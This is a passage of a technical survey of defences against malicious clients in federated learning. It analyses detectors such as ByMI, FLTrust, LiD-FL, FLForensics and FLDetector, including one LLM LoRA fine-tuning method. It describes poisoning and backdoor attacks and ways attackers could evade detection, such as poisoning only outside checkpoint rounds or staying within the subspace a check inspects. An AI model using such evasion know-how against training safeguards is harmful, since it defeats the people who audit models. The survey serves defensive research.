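### Tests with 125 and 150 machines

Qian and colleagues tested ByMI on image classification. A pretrained network turned each image into 20 numbers, and the clients trained a small classifier with 200 parameters on these. The experiments used 150 machines for MNIST and 125 for CIFAR-10, including the server, and each machine held 400 images. About 10% of the clients were malicious (14 for MNIST). The target FDR was 10%. The results are averages over 500 runs, each covering only the first round of training.

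In one attack, the malicious clients trained on data shifted in a random direction. In the other, known as inner-product manipulation, they sent the honest clients' average gradient multiplied by −0.2. The table gives FDR and TPR in per cent.

| Method | Shifted data, MNIST | Shifted data, CIFAR-10 | Reversed gradient, MNIST | Reversed gradient, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByMI with filtering | 6.8 / 98.1 | 5.5 / 81.7 | 6.3 / 99.6 | 5.4 / 100.0 |
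| ByMI with geometric median | 10.2 / 97.4 | 7.4 / 76.4 | 10.2 / 96.2 | 10.0 / 99.6 |
| Krum | 27.1 / 93.8 | 52.5 / 59.4 | 75.2 / 31.9 | 78.9 / 26.4 |
| Classical outlier test | 88.3 / 99.9 | 54.1 / 84.6 | 89.2 / 96.2 | 79.6 / 7.6 |

Filtering computes the centre robustly by looking for outliers in the direction where the gradients vary most. The classical test compares each client's distance from the centre with a large-sample approximation. On MNIST, this approximation was so poor that the test flagged nearly every client.

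The comparison with Krum is partly unfair. Krum needs the number of clients to flag set in advance, and the experimenters set it using 1.2 times the true malicious share. The MNIST figures imply that Krum flagged 18 clients when only 14 were malicious, so at least 22% of its flags had to be wrong. Its FDR of 27.1% is not far above that minimum. The TPR is a fairer comparison because Krum flagged enough clients to catch every attacker. Under the shifted-data attack on CIFAR-10, it caught only 59.4% of them, against ByMI's 81.7%.

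Krum did much worse against the reversed gradient, probably because of the geometry of high dimensions. Suppose there are 200 parameters, and each half-data gradient has noise of variance 1 in every parameter. An honest client's full gradient then has a squared distance of about 100 from the centre, give or take 10. Attackers who all send the same noise-free vector at a squared distance of 60 are closer to the centre than almost any honest client, so a rule based on distance ranks them as the most trustworthy. ByMI instead takes the product of two independent halves, in which the noise averages to zero. Honest scores are therefore spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 14, while the attackers score 60.

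ByMI's weaker result on CIFAR-10 comes mostly from a minority of runs. With shifted data, it caught every attacker in 73.6% of runs. Its overall TPR of 81.7% means that it caught about 31% of attackers on average in the other runs. There were about 12 attackers, barely more than the ten flags that the threshold requires, so a few attackers with weak signals could prevent the server from flagging anyone.

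The same pattern is clearer in a test with a convolutional neural network on MNIST, again with 10% of clients sending reversed gradients. ByMI caught every attacker in 70% of runs, and its TPR was also 70%, so it must have caught none in the remaining runs. There were only 50 runs, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not comfortably cover networks of this size.

When many clients are malicious, ByMI's accuracy depends heavily on how the centre is estimated. With 30% of the MNIST clients sending reversed gradients, ByMI had an FDR of 9.0% with filtering but 66.6% with the geometric median, close to the 70% that would result from flagging every client. At 45% malicious, filtering did worse, with an FDR of 18.7% and a TPR of 88.4%. A version that also projects the gradients onto their direction of greatest variance had an FDR of 10.0% and caught every attacker.

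### Flagging fewer than ten clients

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, adapt ByMI to networks without a central server. Each machine exchanges gradients with its neighbours, scores them as ByMI does, and then ignores any neighbours it flags. The method still requires that honest machines form a majority and have data from the same distribution.

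The new threshold leaves out the 1 in the numerator, which lets a machine flag a single neighbour but weakens the limit on false alarms. If no neighbour is malicious and the scores are symmetric, the score farthest from zero is positive half the time. Whenever it is positive, the fraction at that score is 0/1, so the machine flags at least one honest neighbour. The FDR without attackers is therefore at least 50%, whatever the target.

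Zhang and colleagues replace the lost guarantee with two others. If a machine has enough malicious neighbours, the proportion of honest ones among those it flags stays close to the target with high probability. If it has few, and the number of machines m is large, it flags at most 2(log m)³ honest neighbours. For the 150 machines in their experiments, this limit is about 252, which is more than the whole network. For 10,000 machines, it would be about 1,560.

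The measured results are much better than that. Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks and three ways of starting the training on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, for a total of 18 combinations. In each, 20% of the machines were malicious and the target for mistaken flags was 20%. In 17 combinations, every honest machine identified all its malicious neighbours, and in the other the figure was 99.3%. The average proportion of mistaken flags ranged from 3.6% to 39.9% and exceeded the target in five combinations, although the paper's text describes the results as below 20%. Each figure is an average over only five runs.

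Detection happens once, after a warm-up of 30 or 100 rounds out of 500. The machines need this warm-up because they start with different models, and their gradients are comparable only once the models nearly agree. Two of the three warm-up methods require each machine to know how many of its neighbours are malicious, so the full procedure can depend on that number even though the test itself does not. A malicious machine that behaves well until the test keeps its connections afterwards.

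### Exact filtering with a known number of attackers

If the server knows the number of attackers, it can set the number of clients to flag directly, without estimating the FDR. The histogram filter in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* works this way, and the paper proves how wide the gap between honest and malicious clients must be. Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on held-out data to put an interval around each new prediction, wide enough to contain the true value, say, 90% of the time. After training, each client sends a histogram of its errors, and a malicious client can distort the intervals by sending a false one.

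Suppose B of the K clients are malicious, and let h = K − B be the number of honest ones. The server gives each client a score, the sum of its distances to the h − 1 clients farthest from it, and removes the B clients with the highest scores. Assume that honest histograms lie within a distance r of one point, malicious histograms lie within r′ of another, and the two points are Δ apart. The triangle inequality then limits all the distances that matter:

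- Two honest clients are at most 2r apart.
- An honest and a malicious client are at least Δ − r − r′ and at most Δ + r + r′ apart.

Every malicious client has h honest clients far away from it, so its score is at least (h − 1)(Δ − r − r′). An honest client has at most B malicious clients among its farthest neighbours, and the rest are honest and close. Its score is at most B(Δ + r + r′) + (h − 1 − B)·2r. If

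(h − 1)(Δ − r − r′) > B(Δ + r + r′) + (h − 1 − B)·2r

then every malicious client has a higher score than every honest one, and the B highest scores belong to exactly the B malicious clients. The proof also requires B < h − 1, which is slightly stronger than an honest majority. It doesn't matter whether the malicious histograms resemble one another, except through r′.

If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and all send the same histogram, the condition becomes Δ > 3.7r. With 40 malicious clients, it is Δ > 7.2r. The server needs B both to compute the scores and to decide how many clients to remove.

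The radius r has a part that shrinks with the number of examples per client and a part that comes from errors in training. In the paper's main experiment, each client had 1,000 examples and a histogram of 100 bins. At a 5% failure probability, the first part alone gives r ≈ 0.80, so Δ would have to exceed 2.9. Two histograms can be at most √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. For the theorem to apply, the experiment would need at least 4,300 examples per client, even with perfect training and attackers as far away as possible.

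The filter nevertheless removed all 20 malicious clients there and no honest ones. The malicious clients reported errors that were all zero, ten times too large, or obscured by added noise. Another rule, designed for an unknown number of attackers, flags clients unusually far from the median histogram. It also caught all 20, but it flagged about one honest client on average and has no theorem to support it.

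Detection was harder on a superconductor dataset, where the clients' data differed and the attackers added noise to their errors. With 25 bins, the filter found only 71.5% to 73.8% of the attackers. The filter always removes 20 clients, so it removed an honest client for each attacker it missed, and more than a quarter of the clients it removed were honest. With 200 bins, it found over 99% of the attackers. Using more bins increases the theorem's radius and weakens its guarantee, but it improved detection in this experiment.

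### Honest clients with different tasks

ByMI and the histogram filter both assume that honest clients are alike. He, Chen and Feng (2026), in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*, prove a one-round result that allows honest clients to differ in a restricted way. LoRA adapts a large language model efficiently by leaving a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and learning an addition BA, the product of two thin matrices whose inner dimension r, the rank, is small.

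The method, CLAIR, assumes that honest clients share nearly the same A but may have different Bs. Each client fine-tunes the model locally and sends its adapted weights once. The server subtracts these weights in pairs, which cancels the original model's weights W₀, so the server doesn't need to know them. For two honest clients, the difference is approximately (Bⱼ − Bₖ)A, whose rows lie in the small space spanned by the rows of A. If one of the two clients is contaminated, part of the difference usually lies outside that space.

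The server estimates the shared space from all the differences together. Two clients match if the part of their difference outside this space is below a threshold, and the server counts each client's matches. With seven honest and three contaminated clients, an honest client matches the six other honest ones, while a contaminated client can match at most the two other contaminated ones. The server separates the two groups by keeping every client that matches at least half of the others. This works for any honest majority, without needing the number of contaminated clients.

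He and colleagues prove that the server recovers exactly the honest set with a probability that tends to one as the number of clients grows. The proof assumes that every honest client differs enough from every contaminated one outside the shared space. It also assumes that the honest clients' Bs vary enough to reveal that space, so the result requires some heterogeneity. An attacker who changes only B stays inside the space and escapes detection. An honest client whose task needs a different A counts as contaminated, because the definition includes weakly related clients as well as hostile ones.

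The theorem tolerates far fewer contaminated clients than its mention of a majority suggests. It relies on an earlier result about recovering the shared space, which requires

√(μrs/G) < ab/(1 + a)²

Here s/G is the share of client pairs that include a contaminated client, μ is at least 1, and a and b lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is always less than 1/4, so even if μ and r are both 1, fewer than one pair in 16 may include a contaminated client. That allows at most three contaminated clients among 100, or one at rank 2. The simulations by He and colleagues use rank 2 with 40% of the clients contaminated, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

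### Checks before training

A server could also compare clients before training begins. *RIPPLE in Still Water* (2026) groups clients with similar data by computing a fingerprint of each client's data with a fixed mathematical transform, which needs no labels or trained model. The method isn't meant to find malicious clients, but its proofs are relevant to detection. The distance between two fingerprints is never greater than the distance between the underlying data, so small differences, such as those from a badly calibrated sensor, cannot make an honest client look like an outlier. This helps limit false alarms but doesn't ensure detection, because very different data could still have similar fingerprints. A malicious client that computes its own fingerprint could also report one from ordinary data and then train on different data.

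## Proofs that replace an honest majority or a known attacker count

The histogram filter needs the exact number of attackers, and CLAIR keeps whichever group of clients is in the majority. A server that can rely on neither an exact count nor an honest majority needs other information. Researchers have proved guarantees for servers that have an upper limit on the number of attackers, a clean dataset, or an example of the damage done. Other guarantees apply when the server trains several models instead of one. Most of these guarantees protect the model without identifying the attackers. Only FLForensics is designed to identify them, starting from an input that the finished model gets wrong.

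### Guessing the number of attackers

The trimmed mean and Krum are set to tolerate a number of attackers f̂, which the server has to guess. Chen and colleagues work out what happens when the true number f differs from f̂.

Suppose 12 honest clients send 0 and four attackers send 1,000,000. A trimmed mean set for three attackers discards the three highest and three lowest values and averages the other ten, one of which is 1,000,000, so it outputs 100,000. Since the honest updates have no spread, the robust-aggregation guarantee fails for every constant κ. Chen and colleagues prove that for any guess f̂ there is a rule that satisfies the guarantee for f̂ attackers and fails it for every larger number. Training with such a rule can diverge from any starting model, at any constant step size. The median avoids this failure because it takes no f̂ and works for any honest majority.

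Guessing too high costs less, but the cost is unavoidable. Suppose 12 clients send 0, four send 1, and the rule is set for four attackers. The 12 matching clients have no spread, so the guarantee forces the rule to return exactly 0. If all 16 clients are honest, the true average is 0.25, and the rule has ignored four of them. The squared error is 0.0625, a third of the updates' spread of 0.1875. For n clients and f̂ ≥ f, the general bound is

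κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

Chen and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients whose data differed strongly. The attackers sent random noise. The table lists the bound and the accuracy in per cent.

| Guess f̂ | Bound on κ, no attackers | Accuracy, no attackers | Bound on κ, four attackers | Accuracy, four attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.6 | no guarantee | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 51.9 | no guarantee | 11.5 |
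| 4 | 0.33 | 48.5 | 0.50 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 43.4 | 1.40 | 43.7 |

Missing a single attacker reduced accuracy almost to the 10% expected from random guessing. Assuming seven attackers when there were none lowered accuracy by 22 points, but by only 2.4 points when the clients' data were nearly alike. This fits the theory, in which the remaining squared gradient can be as large as the bound on κ multiplied by the heterogeneity. At f̂ = 4, accuracy was higher with four attackers than with none, probably because trimming removed the attackers' extreme values instead of honest ones.

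The theory is more precise about how the error grows than about how large it is. Chen and colleagues construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times the lower bound, and their convergence proof multiplies κ by another 90. With 16 clients and a correct guess of four attackers, the remaining squared gradient could therefore be between 0.5 and 3,780 times the heterogeneity bound.

A server that doesn't know the number of attackers can set f̂ to the largest integer below half the number of clients, which is seven here. The trimmed mean then averages the two middle values of each coordinate, which makes it the median. The median therefore needs no attacker count, but it is the case where overestimation does the most harm, as in the last row of the table.

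A detector that always flags f̂ clients, where f̂ is a guess at the number of attackers, must make mistakes when the guess is wrong. This applied to Krum in the tests of ByMI, a method that doesn't need to be given the number of attackers.

### Trusted data in place of a majority

When 50 clients send −1 and 50 send +1, the updates do not show which group is honest. If the server trains on its own clean data and gets +0.9, it can trust the clients that sent +1. It could do the same if 99 clients sent −1 and one sent +1, because the comparison does not depend on how many clients agree.

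Two early methods use this idea differently. FLTrust weights each update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. Zeno, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta published in 2019, measures how much each update lowers the loss on a validation sample and discards a fixed number of the worst updates, so it still requires an estimate of the attacker count.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, report an error in Zeno's convergence proof. Zeno draws a new validation sample in each round. The proof treats the loss on that sample as an unbiased estimate of the true loss at the next model, but the estimate is biased because the server used the same sample to choose that model.

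Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, need only an honest server with trusted data and one honest client per round. Their argument is easiest to follow when the server keeps just one of the models it receives, the one with the lowest loss on its own data. Write L for the true loss and S for the loss on the server's data, and suppose the two never differ by more than e. The chosen model's S is no higher than the honest clients' average S, so

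L(chosen) ≤ S(chosen) + e ≤ honest average of S + e ≤ honest average of L + 2e

If the honest models have an average loss of 0.50 and e is 0.03, the chosen model's true loss is at most 0.56. This holds even if only one client in 1,000 is honest. An attacker may have supplied the chosen model. It would still perform about as well as an honest one, but it could contain a backdoor.

Kritharakis and colleagues state that e is of order 1/M, where M is the number of trusted examples. This is optimistic, because the random error of an average normally shrinks as 1/√M, so halving e takes four times as much data. They omit the full proof, and their sketch covers only a server that keeps a single model. The method they tested uses 2-means clustering to split the clients' losses into a low and a high group, then averages the models in the low group. Unless all losses are equal, the high group includes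 the client with the highest loss, so a server that treated that group as malicious would flag at least one honest client in every round without attackers.

The clustering method protected the model well in tests with ten clients holding similar data, five of which turned malicious at round 15 of 50. The model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 64.9% and 65.5% under three attacks, compared with 67.0% without an attack. Multi-Krum, which averages several of the updates that Krum ranks as most trustworthy, did equally well on CIFAR-10 when given the true number of attackers. On MNIST with falsified labels, Multi-Krum's accuracy fell to 49.8%, while the clustering method reached 98.4%. However, the server's trusted set for CIFAR-10 was large, with about 5,000 examples, as many as each client held.

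### Trusted data that do not represent the clients

Bant, the main method of Molodtsov and colleagues, also works with one honest client. The server tests each client's gradient separately and measures how much it lowers the loss on the trusted data. Gradients that raise this loss have no effect in that round. The server weights the others in proportion to how much they lower the loss, and blends each weight with the client's weight from earlier rounds. Blending steadies training, since an honest gradient can raise the loss by chance, but it requires the server to recognise clients from one round to the next.

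For convex losses, Molodtsov and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient is at most

a term that shrinks with more rounds + a term for gradient noise + 3H + 4E(N)

The squared distance between any honest client's gradient and the overall gradient is at most H plus an allowance that grows with the overall gradient. E(N) is the error from having only N trusted examples, and is of order 1/N. The shrinking term is proportional to the total number of clients divided by the number of honest ones, so with one honest client in 100, it is 100 times as large as with no attackers. The method then needs more rounds, but the limit it approaches is no worse.

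The drawback of Bant's guarantee is the term 3H, which remains even when every client is honest. With an honest majority, the unavoidable error found by Karimireddy and colleagues shrinks as the share of malicious clients falls. Bant's guarantee does not improve in this way because the server uses its own data to evaluate every client.

In the earlier example, eight clients have a best model of 0 and two have a best model of 5. If all ten are honest, the best model overall is 1. If the server's trusted data resemble those of the eight, a small step towards 5 from any model between 0 and 5 raises the loss on the trusted data. Bant therefore ignores the other two clients, and the model settles at 0, where the squared average gradient is 1 (with μ = 1). If the trusted data resemble those of the two instead, the model settles at 5, where the squared average gradient is 16. Collecting more trusted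 data from the same source reduces E(N) but not H.

So even with trusted data, a server has difficulty telling an unusual honest client from an attacker, and it favours clients that resemble its own sample. If it flagged every client with a zero weight, it would flag the two unusual hospitals in every round.

Experiments with FLTrust suggest that small mismatches do little harm but large ones do more. *FLTrust* (2020) reports that 100 trusted examples were enough on MNIST, then varies the share of them that comes from a single digit. The error under attack was 5% when that share was 10%, an even mix, and stayed at or below 8% for shares up to 40%. *XFED* (2026) repeats the test on Purchase, a set of shopping records, with 20% malicious clients. Its measure of attack damage rose from 8.8 when 10% of the trusted examples came from one class to 17.1 when 90% did.

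Bant's hardest test used heart recordings from five hospitals. The server's trusted data were 100 recordings from a public collection outside those hospitals, so they did not perfectly match the hospitals' data. Four of the five hospitals attacked by sending the honest average gradient multiplied by −0.5. Bant's F1 score for atrial fibrillation was 0.68, against 0.83 without an attack. FLTrust scored 0.13 and undefended training 0.04. The F1 score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct. The theorem for convex losses does not cover these experiments, because they trained neural networks and used an adaptive step size.

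The evidence on whether FLTrust itself survives a malicious majority is mixed. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024) say in *LiD-FL* that it does, but in Molodtsov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests its accuracy fell to 10% when 60% of the clients reversed their gradients, and was only 25% when 40% did. This is surprising because a reversed update should point away from the server's own update and receive little or no weight.

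### Several models, one of them good

LiD-FL applies list-decoding to training, so the server needs no trusted data to cope with a malicious majority. In list-decoding, the server returns several candidate answers instead of one. For example, if 50 clients report −1 and 50 report +1, a server that returns both values is certain to include the honest answer.

The server keeps a list of q models. In each round, it picks one model and one client at random, and the client trains that model further. The server adds the result to the list and sends all q + 1 models to every client. Each client votes for one model, and honest clients choose the one with the lowest loss on their own data. The server then drops the model with the fewest votes.

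A model cannot come last if its votes exceed the average, which is the number of clients divided by q + 1. Suppose 14 of 35 clients are honest, a share of 40%. With q = 2, there are three candidates and the average is 11.7 votes. If all 14 honest clients choose the same model, it survives however the other 21 vote. In general, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down, where γ is the honest share.

The server needs a lower bound on γ to decide how many models to keep. If only seven of the 35 clients are honest and the server keeps two models, the 28 malicious clients can give 14 votes to each of two bad models, and the server drops the good one, which gets only seven. It would need to keep five models. Keeping any fixed number of models fails against an attacker who can add enough fake clients (Sybils). If 100 Sybils join 14 honest clients and 21 attackers, the honest share drops to about 10%,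 and the server must keep nine models.

Liu and colleagues prove that the best model on the list converges to within a fixed error of the optimum if the clients' data come from one distribution and the loss is strongly convex. A round makes progress only if the server picks both the best model and an honest client, which happens with probability at least γ/q. This bound is one round in five when γ = 0.4 and q = 2, and one in 25 when γ = 0.2 and q = 5. The fixed error is proportional to q/γ, so it is five times larger in the second case.

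The theorem also needs enough clients for honest votes to outweigh chance errors, but the published proof omits a square when it applies Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average strays far from its expected value. Suppose γ = 0.4, q = 2, each loss estimate is accurate with probability 0.99, and the user accepts a 5% chance of failure over 1,000 rounds. The stated condition then requires about 90 clients, whereas the experiments used 35. Restoring the square raises the requirement to about 660, although a sharper inequality would reduce that number.

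In the experiments on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, the clients trained a convolutional network and 60% of them were malicious. Across six attacks, LiD-FL's lowest accuracy was 71%, while each of the four other methods fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. Under random noise, a method that limits the length of updates reached 78%, compared with LiD-FL's 71%. LiD-FL's figures are for the best model on its final list, as measured on the clients' test data. An honest client can choose a model this way, but the server can't because it has no data.

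For the same reason, the server cannot identify the honest clients. It could treat a vote for another model as suspicious if it could identify the good model, but the list exists because the server cannot do that.

### Votes that attackers cannot overturn

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) protects individual predictions. The server trains many models, each on a small random subset of clients, and the models vote on the label of each new input. A malicious client can corrupt only the models whose subsets include it.

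With n clients, m of them malicious, and subsets of size k, the share of subsets without a malicious client is

c = (n − m choose k) / (n choose k)

In the worst case, every model outside that share switches its vote from the leading label to the runner-up. The leading label loses up to 1 − c of the votes and the runner-up gains the same amount, so the prediction cannot change if the leading label's margin is greater than 2(1 − c).

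The main experiment used 1,000 clients and subsets of ten. With 20 malicious clients, c is about 0.816, so the margin has to exceed 36.7 percentage points. A vote of 70% to 30%, for example, is safe. On MNIST, 88% of the test images were classified correctly with a large enough margin, so accuracy stays at or above 88% whatever 20 malicious clients do. A single model trained by federated averaging has a certified accuracy of zero if even one client is malicious.

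The server doesn't need to know the number of attackers during training, because it can calculate afterwards how many attackers each prediction can withstand. The calculation works even if the attackers have already taken part, since removing them could shift the votes no more than their attack could. A user still needs an upper limit on the number of attackers to know whether a prediction is safe.

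The method also needs far more than an honest majority. No margin can exceed 100%, so more than half of the subsets must be free of malicious clients. With subsets of ten from 1,000 clients, this allows at most 66 attackers. In the experiment, certified accuracy fell to zero at 61 because the server trained only 500 models. Even if all 500 agree, the lower confidence limit on the leader's share is about 96.8%, which leaves a margin too small for 61 attackers. Smaller subsets tolerate a larger share of attackers, but each model has less data to learn from. In a test with 30 smartphone users and subsets of two, the certificates held for up to eight attackers.

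Cao and colleagues prove that no better certificate is possible without further assumptions about how the individual models are trained. Their result covers even attackers who plant a backdoor, if the votes on the given input have a large enough margin. But the proof only counts the subsets that could contain an attacker and does not identify which ones do. A vote against the majority does not identify them either, because that model may have been trained by ten honest clients with little relevant data.

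### Starting from a known mistake

A server may learn of an attack only when the finished model makes a suspicious mistake. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents FLForensics, which uses that mistake to trace the clients responsible. It is designed for targeted attacks, in which the model gives certain inputs a label chosen by the attacker but otherwise works normally.

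During training, the server stores the global model and every client's update at regular checkpoints, by default every tenth round. Suppose it later finds an input x that the model wrongly gives the label y. It calculates for each client

sᵢ = −Σ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, y; wₜ)ᵀ gᵢ,ₜ

where the sum runs over the checkpoints, αₜ is the learning rate, wₜ is the global model, and gᵢ,ₜ is the client's update. The loss ℓ is low when the model gives x the label y. A high score therefore means that the client's updates pushed the model towards the mistake.

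Honest clients with many genuine examples of y may also score highly, because their updates make the model more likely to choose y for any input. The server therefore calculates a second score, s′, from an input x′ unrelated to the attack, which by default is random noise labelled y. Clients with many genuine examples score highly on both inputs, while attackers should score highly only on x. The server groups clients with similar pairs of scores. Among the groups whose average s is positive, it flags those with a low ratio of s′ to s.

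The proof rests on a formal definition of poisoning. At every checkpoint, for every malicious client i and every honest client j,

ℓ(x, y; w + gᵢ) ≤ ℓ(x, y; w + gⱼ) and ℓ(x′, y; w + gᵢ) ≥ ℓ(x′, y; w + gⱼ)

Here x′ is a genuine input whose correct label is y. In words, each malicious update favours the mistake at least as much as any honest update does, and helps with the genuine input no more than any honest update does. The proof also assumes that the loss is linear near the current model and that every client takes part in every checkpoint round. Linearity turns each inequality into one about the terms of the scores, and adding these up over the checkpoints gives

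s′ᵢ − sᵢ ≤ s′ⱼ − sⱼ

Malicious clients therefore have the lowest values of s′ − s. This result requires neither an honest majority nor a known attacker count, but the definition, a separation assumption about each update's effect on two inputs, already contains most of the conclusion. The definition allows ties, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a gap between malicious and benign clients or limit how many clients the grouping step misclassifies. If there were no ties and the server knew the number of attackers, it could flag that many clients from the bottom of the ranking.

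Jia and colleagues also derive the ordering of the ratios s′/s that the method uses, but this step fails when the second scores are negative. For example, an attacker with s = 10 and s′ = −1 has a ratio of −0.1, while an honest client with s = 1 and s′ = −1 has a ratio of −1 and looks more suspicious.

The experimental results are much stronger than the theorem. Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. It classified every client correctly in 11 of the 15 combinations. At worst, it flagged three of the 80 honest clients (a false positive rate of 3.8%), and 13% of its flags in that test were wrong. It missed at most 12.5% of the attackers. With 40% of the clients malicious, it flagged no honest clients and missed 5% of the attackers. In one of the less successful cases, retraining without the flagged clients cut the attack's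 success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%.

FLForensics depends on starting from an input that the attackers targeted. When a backdoor trigger was too small to work, the method missed all 20 attackers and flagged ten honest clients. It also fails against attacks that reduce accuracy generally, because no particular input separates attackers from honest clients. Jia and colleagues offer a test for whether a mistake comes from a targeted attack. The test was right for 96% of targeted inputs and 98% of ordinary mistakes. If one mistake in 100 is targeted, about two thirds of the inputs that pass this test are ordinary mistakes, and tracing them could lead to accusations against honest clients.

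FLForensics needs no information about clients before training, but it needs their identities and records throughout training. For CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, the stored updates took up 15 gigabytes. An attacker who knew the checkpoint rounds could behave honestly in them and poison the others, which would violate the definition and leave no trace in the stored updates.

| Method | Assumption dropped | Assumption added | What the theorem covers |
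|---|---|---|---|
| Robust aggregation with a guessed count | Exact number of attackers | An upper limit on that number, below one half | Protects the model |
| Loss-based clustering | Honest majority, number of attackers | Trusted data that represent the clients, one honest client per round | Protects the model (proof sketched for keeping one client's model) |
| Bant | Honest majority, number of attackers | Trusted data similar to the clients' data, one honest client per round, lasting identities, convex loss | Protects the model |
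| LiD-FL | Honest majority | A lower bound on the honest share, data from one distribution, strongly convex loss | Protects at least one model on a list |
| Voting by models trained on client subsets | Number of attackers during training | More than half of the subsets free of attackers | Protects individual predictions |
| FLForensics | Honest majority, number of attackers | A known targeted input, stored updates, malicious updates that favour the mistake at every checkpoint | Ranks attackers ahead of honest clients, without a bound on wrong flags |

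## Evidence on clients without lasting identities or records

FLForensics stores clients' updates so that the server can search them after someone discovers a mistake. A server can also use stored updates during training to check whether each client behaves consistently with its own past. ByMI and the other one-round tests need no such records, but they can only compare clients with one another, so an unusual honest client may look like an attacker. A client's history can help to tell the two apart, provided that the client has one and cannot avoid being linked to it by changing its identity.

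### Predicting a client's next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, rely on the way an honest client's gradient changes as the model changes. When the model moves from wₜ₋₁ to wₜ, the gradient follows the equation

gₜ = gₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

Here H is the curvature of the client's loss (the matrix of its second derivatives), averaged along the step. The server has no data to compute H from, so it estimates a single H for all clients by comparing changes in the model with changes in the aggregated update over the last ten rounds. It then predicts each client's next update and measures how far the actual update is from the prediction.

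For example, if the model has one parameter, x, and each client's loss is (x − a)², the gradient is 2(x − a) and the second derivative, H, is 2. Between two rounds, x moves from 10 to 9.5. A typical client with a = 8 sends 4 and then 3, while an unusual client with a = 5 sends 10 and then 9. The server predicts a change of −1 for both, so it flags neither. A one-round test would compare the unusual client's 9 with the other clients' 3 and might flag it. An attacker that sends 4 and then −3 is 6 away from the predicted 3.

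The server divides each client's gap by the sum of all the gaps and averages the result over ten rounds to get a suspicion score. It then uses a statistical test to check whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, the server splits the clients into two groups, flags and removes the group with the higher average score, and starts training again.

This method checks for inconsistency, which an attacker can avoid by following the protocol on falsified data. An attacker who does this satisfies the equation as well as an honest client does. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed that fabricated data can reproduce many gradient attacks.

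Zhang and colleagues prove that a malicious client's expected score is higher than an honest one's, but only under narrow conditions. All data must come from one distribution, the server must use federated averaging with a small learning rate, and every attacker must send the negative of its true gradient in every round. The theorem gives no bound on how many clients the grouping step misclassifies.

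The proof also wrongly treats the attacker's previous update as honest, although in the theorem the attacker reverses every update. An attacker that always reverses is much more consistent than one that suddenly starts. If all clients in the example have a = 8, an attacker that always reverses sends −4 and then −3, a change of +1. With 28% of clients attacking, the reversed updates also lower the server's estimate of H from 2 to 0.88, so the server predicts a change of −0.44. Honest clients' updates then differ from the predictions by 0.56 and attackers' by 1.44. With 60% attacking, a step of the same length gives gaps of 1.2 for honest clients and 0.8 for attackers, so the honest clients look more suspicious. The theorem sets no limit on the malicious share, but in this simple case its conclusion holds only with an honest majority.

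### What FLDetector found

The experiments used 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 300 for FEMNIST, with 28% of them malicious. Zhang and colleagues combined four attacks with four aggregation rules on each dataset. On FEMNIST, FLDetector caught every malicious client in all 16 combinations and flagged at most 20% of the honest clients. It flagged no honest clients on FEMNIST when the aggregation rule was the median.

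FLDetector's weakest results came on CIFAR-10 against A Little Is Enough, an attack that keeps its updates within the normal range of variation. With median aggregation, it caught 93% of the attackers and flagged 15% of the honest clients, so about 30% of the clients it flagged were honest. With plain averaging, it caught only 64% of the attackers.

Removing most of the attackers was enough to protect the model when the server also used a robust aggregation rule. On CIFAR-10 with the median, an attack meant to lower overall accuracy cut it to 27.8%, and FLDetector restored it to 65.9%, compared with 65.8% without attackers. In one MNIST test with plain averaging, however, FLDetector missed three of 28 attackers, and their backdoor still worked on 99.6% of the inputs containing the trigger.

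Zhang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, which penalises its own updates for differing from the server's prediction. Detection became less accurate as the attacker gave this penalty more weight. But the backdoor rarely worked, because updates that matched the prediction did little to implant it. The test covered one backdoor attack, on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation.

In another test, the attackers were active for 50 rounds out of every 100. Their scores rose quickly when an attack began and fell back to the level of honest clients when it stopped. FLDetector's scores therefore reflect only recent behavior, and a server that checked only during the inactive rounds would not detect the attackers.

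Every client took part in every round of these experiments, and detection normally started at round 50. The reported false positive rates all come from runs with attackers, whereas Dou and colleagues measured a 35% rate on CIFAR-10 with no attackers.

### Clients that appear once or return under a new name

FLDetector cannot score a client's first update because it has no earlier update to predict from. It needs 11 updates from the same client to fill its ten-round window. If the server samples 10% of clients in each round, this takes about 110 rounds on average, and each prediction has to cover a much larger change in the model. In cross-device training, the server would usually have no history to use.

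A client with a history may also abandon it. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2025) studies attackers that rejoin after the server detects and disconnects them. It proposes identity-based identification, in which a client proves that it holds a secret key tied to its identity. In a proof of concept with a central server, this kept disconnected attackers out. The scheme doesn't need a conventional certificate authority, but someone still has to issue the keys, and a ban lasts only if the issuer refuses to register the same attacker twice.

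Easy re-registration would be especially damaging to FLDetector, because its server restarts training after each detection. An attacker that could always rejoin under a new name might force repeated restarts without ever corrupting the final model.

### What a pseudonym can do

A pseudonym, such as a random number that a phone keeps between rounds, lets the server link a client's updates to one another. The server needs a real identity, such as a hospital's licence, to tell whether two pseudonyms belong to different people.

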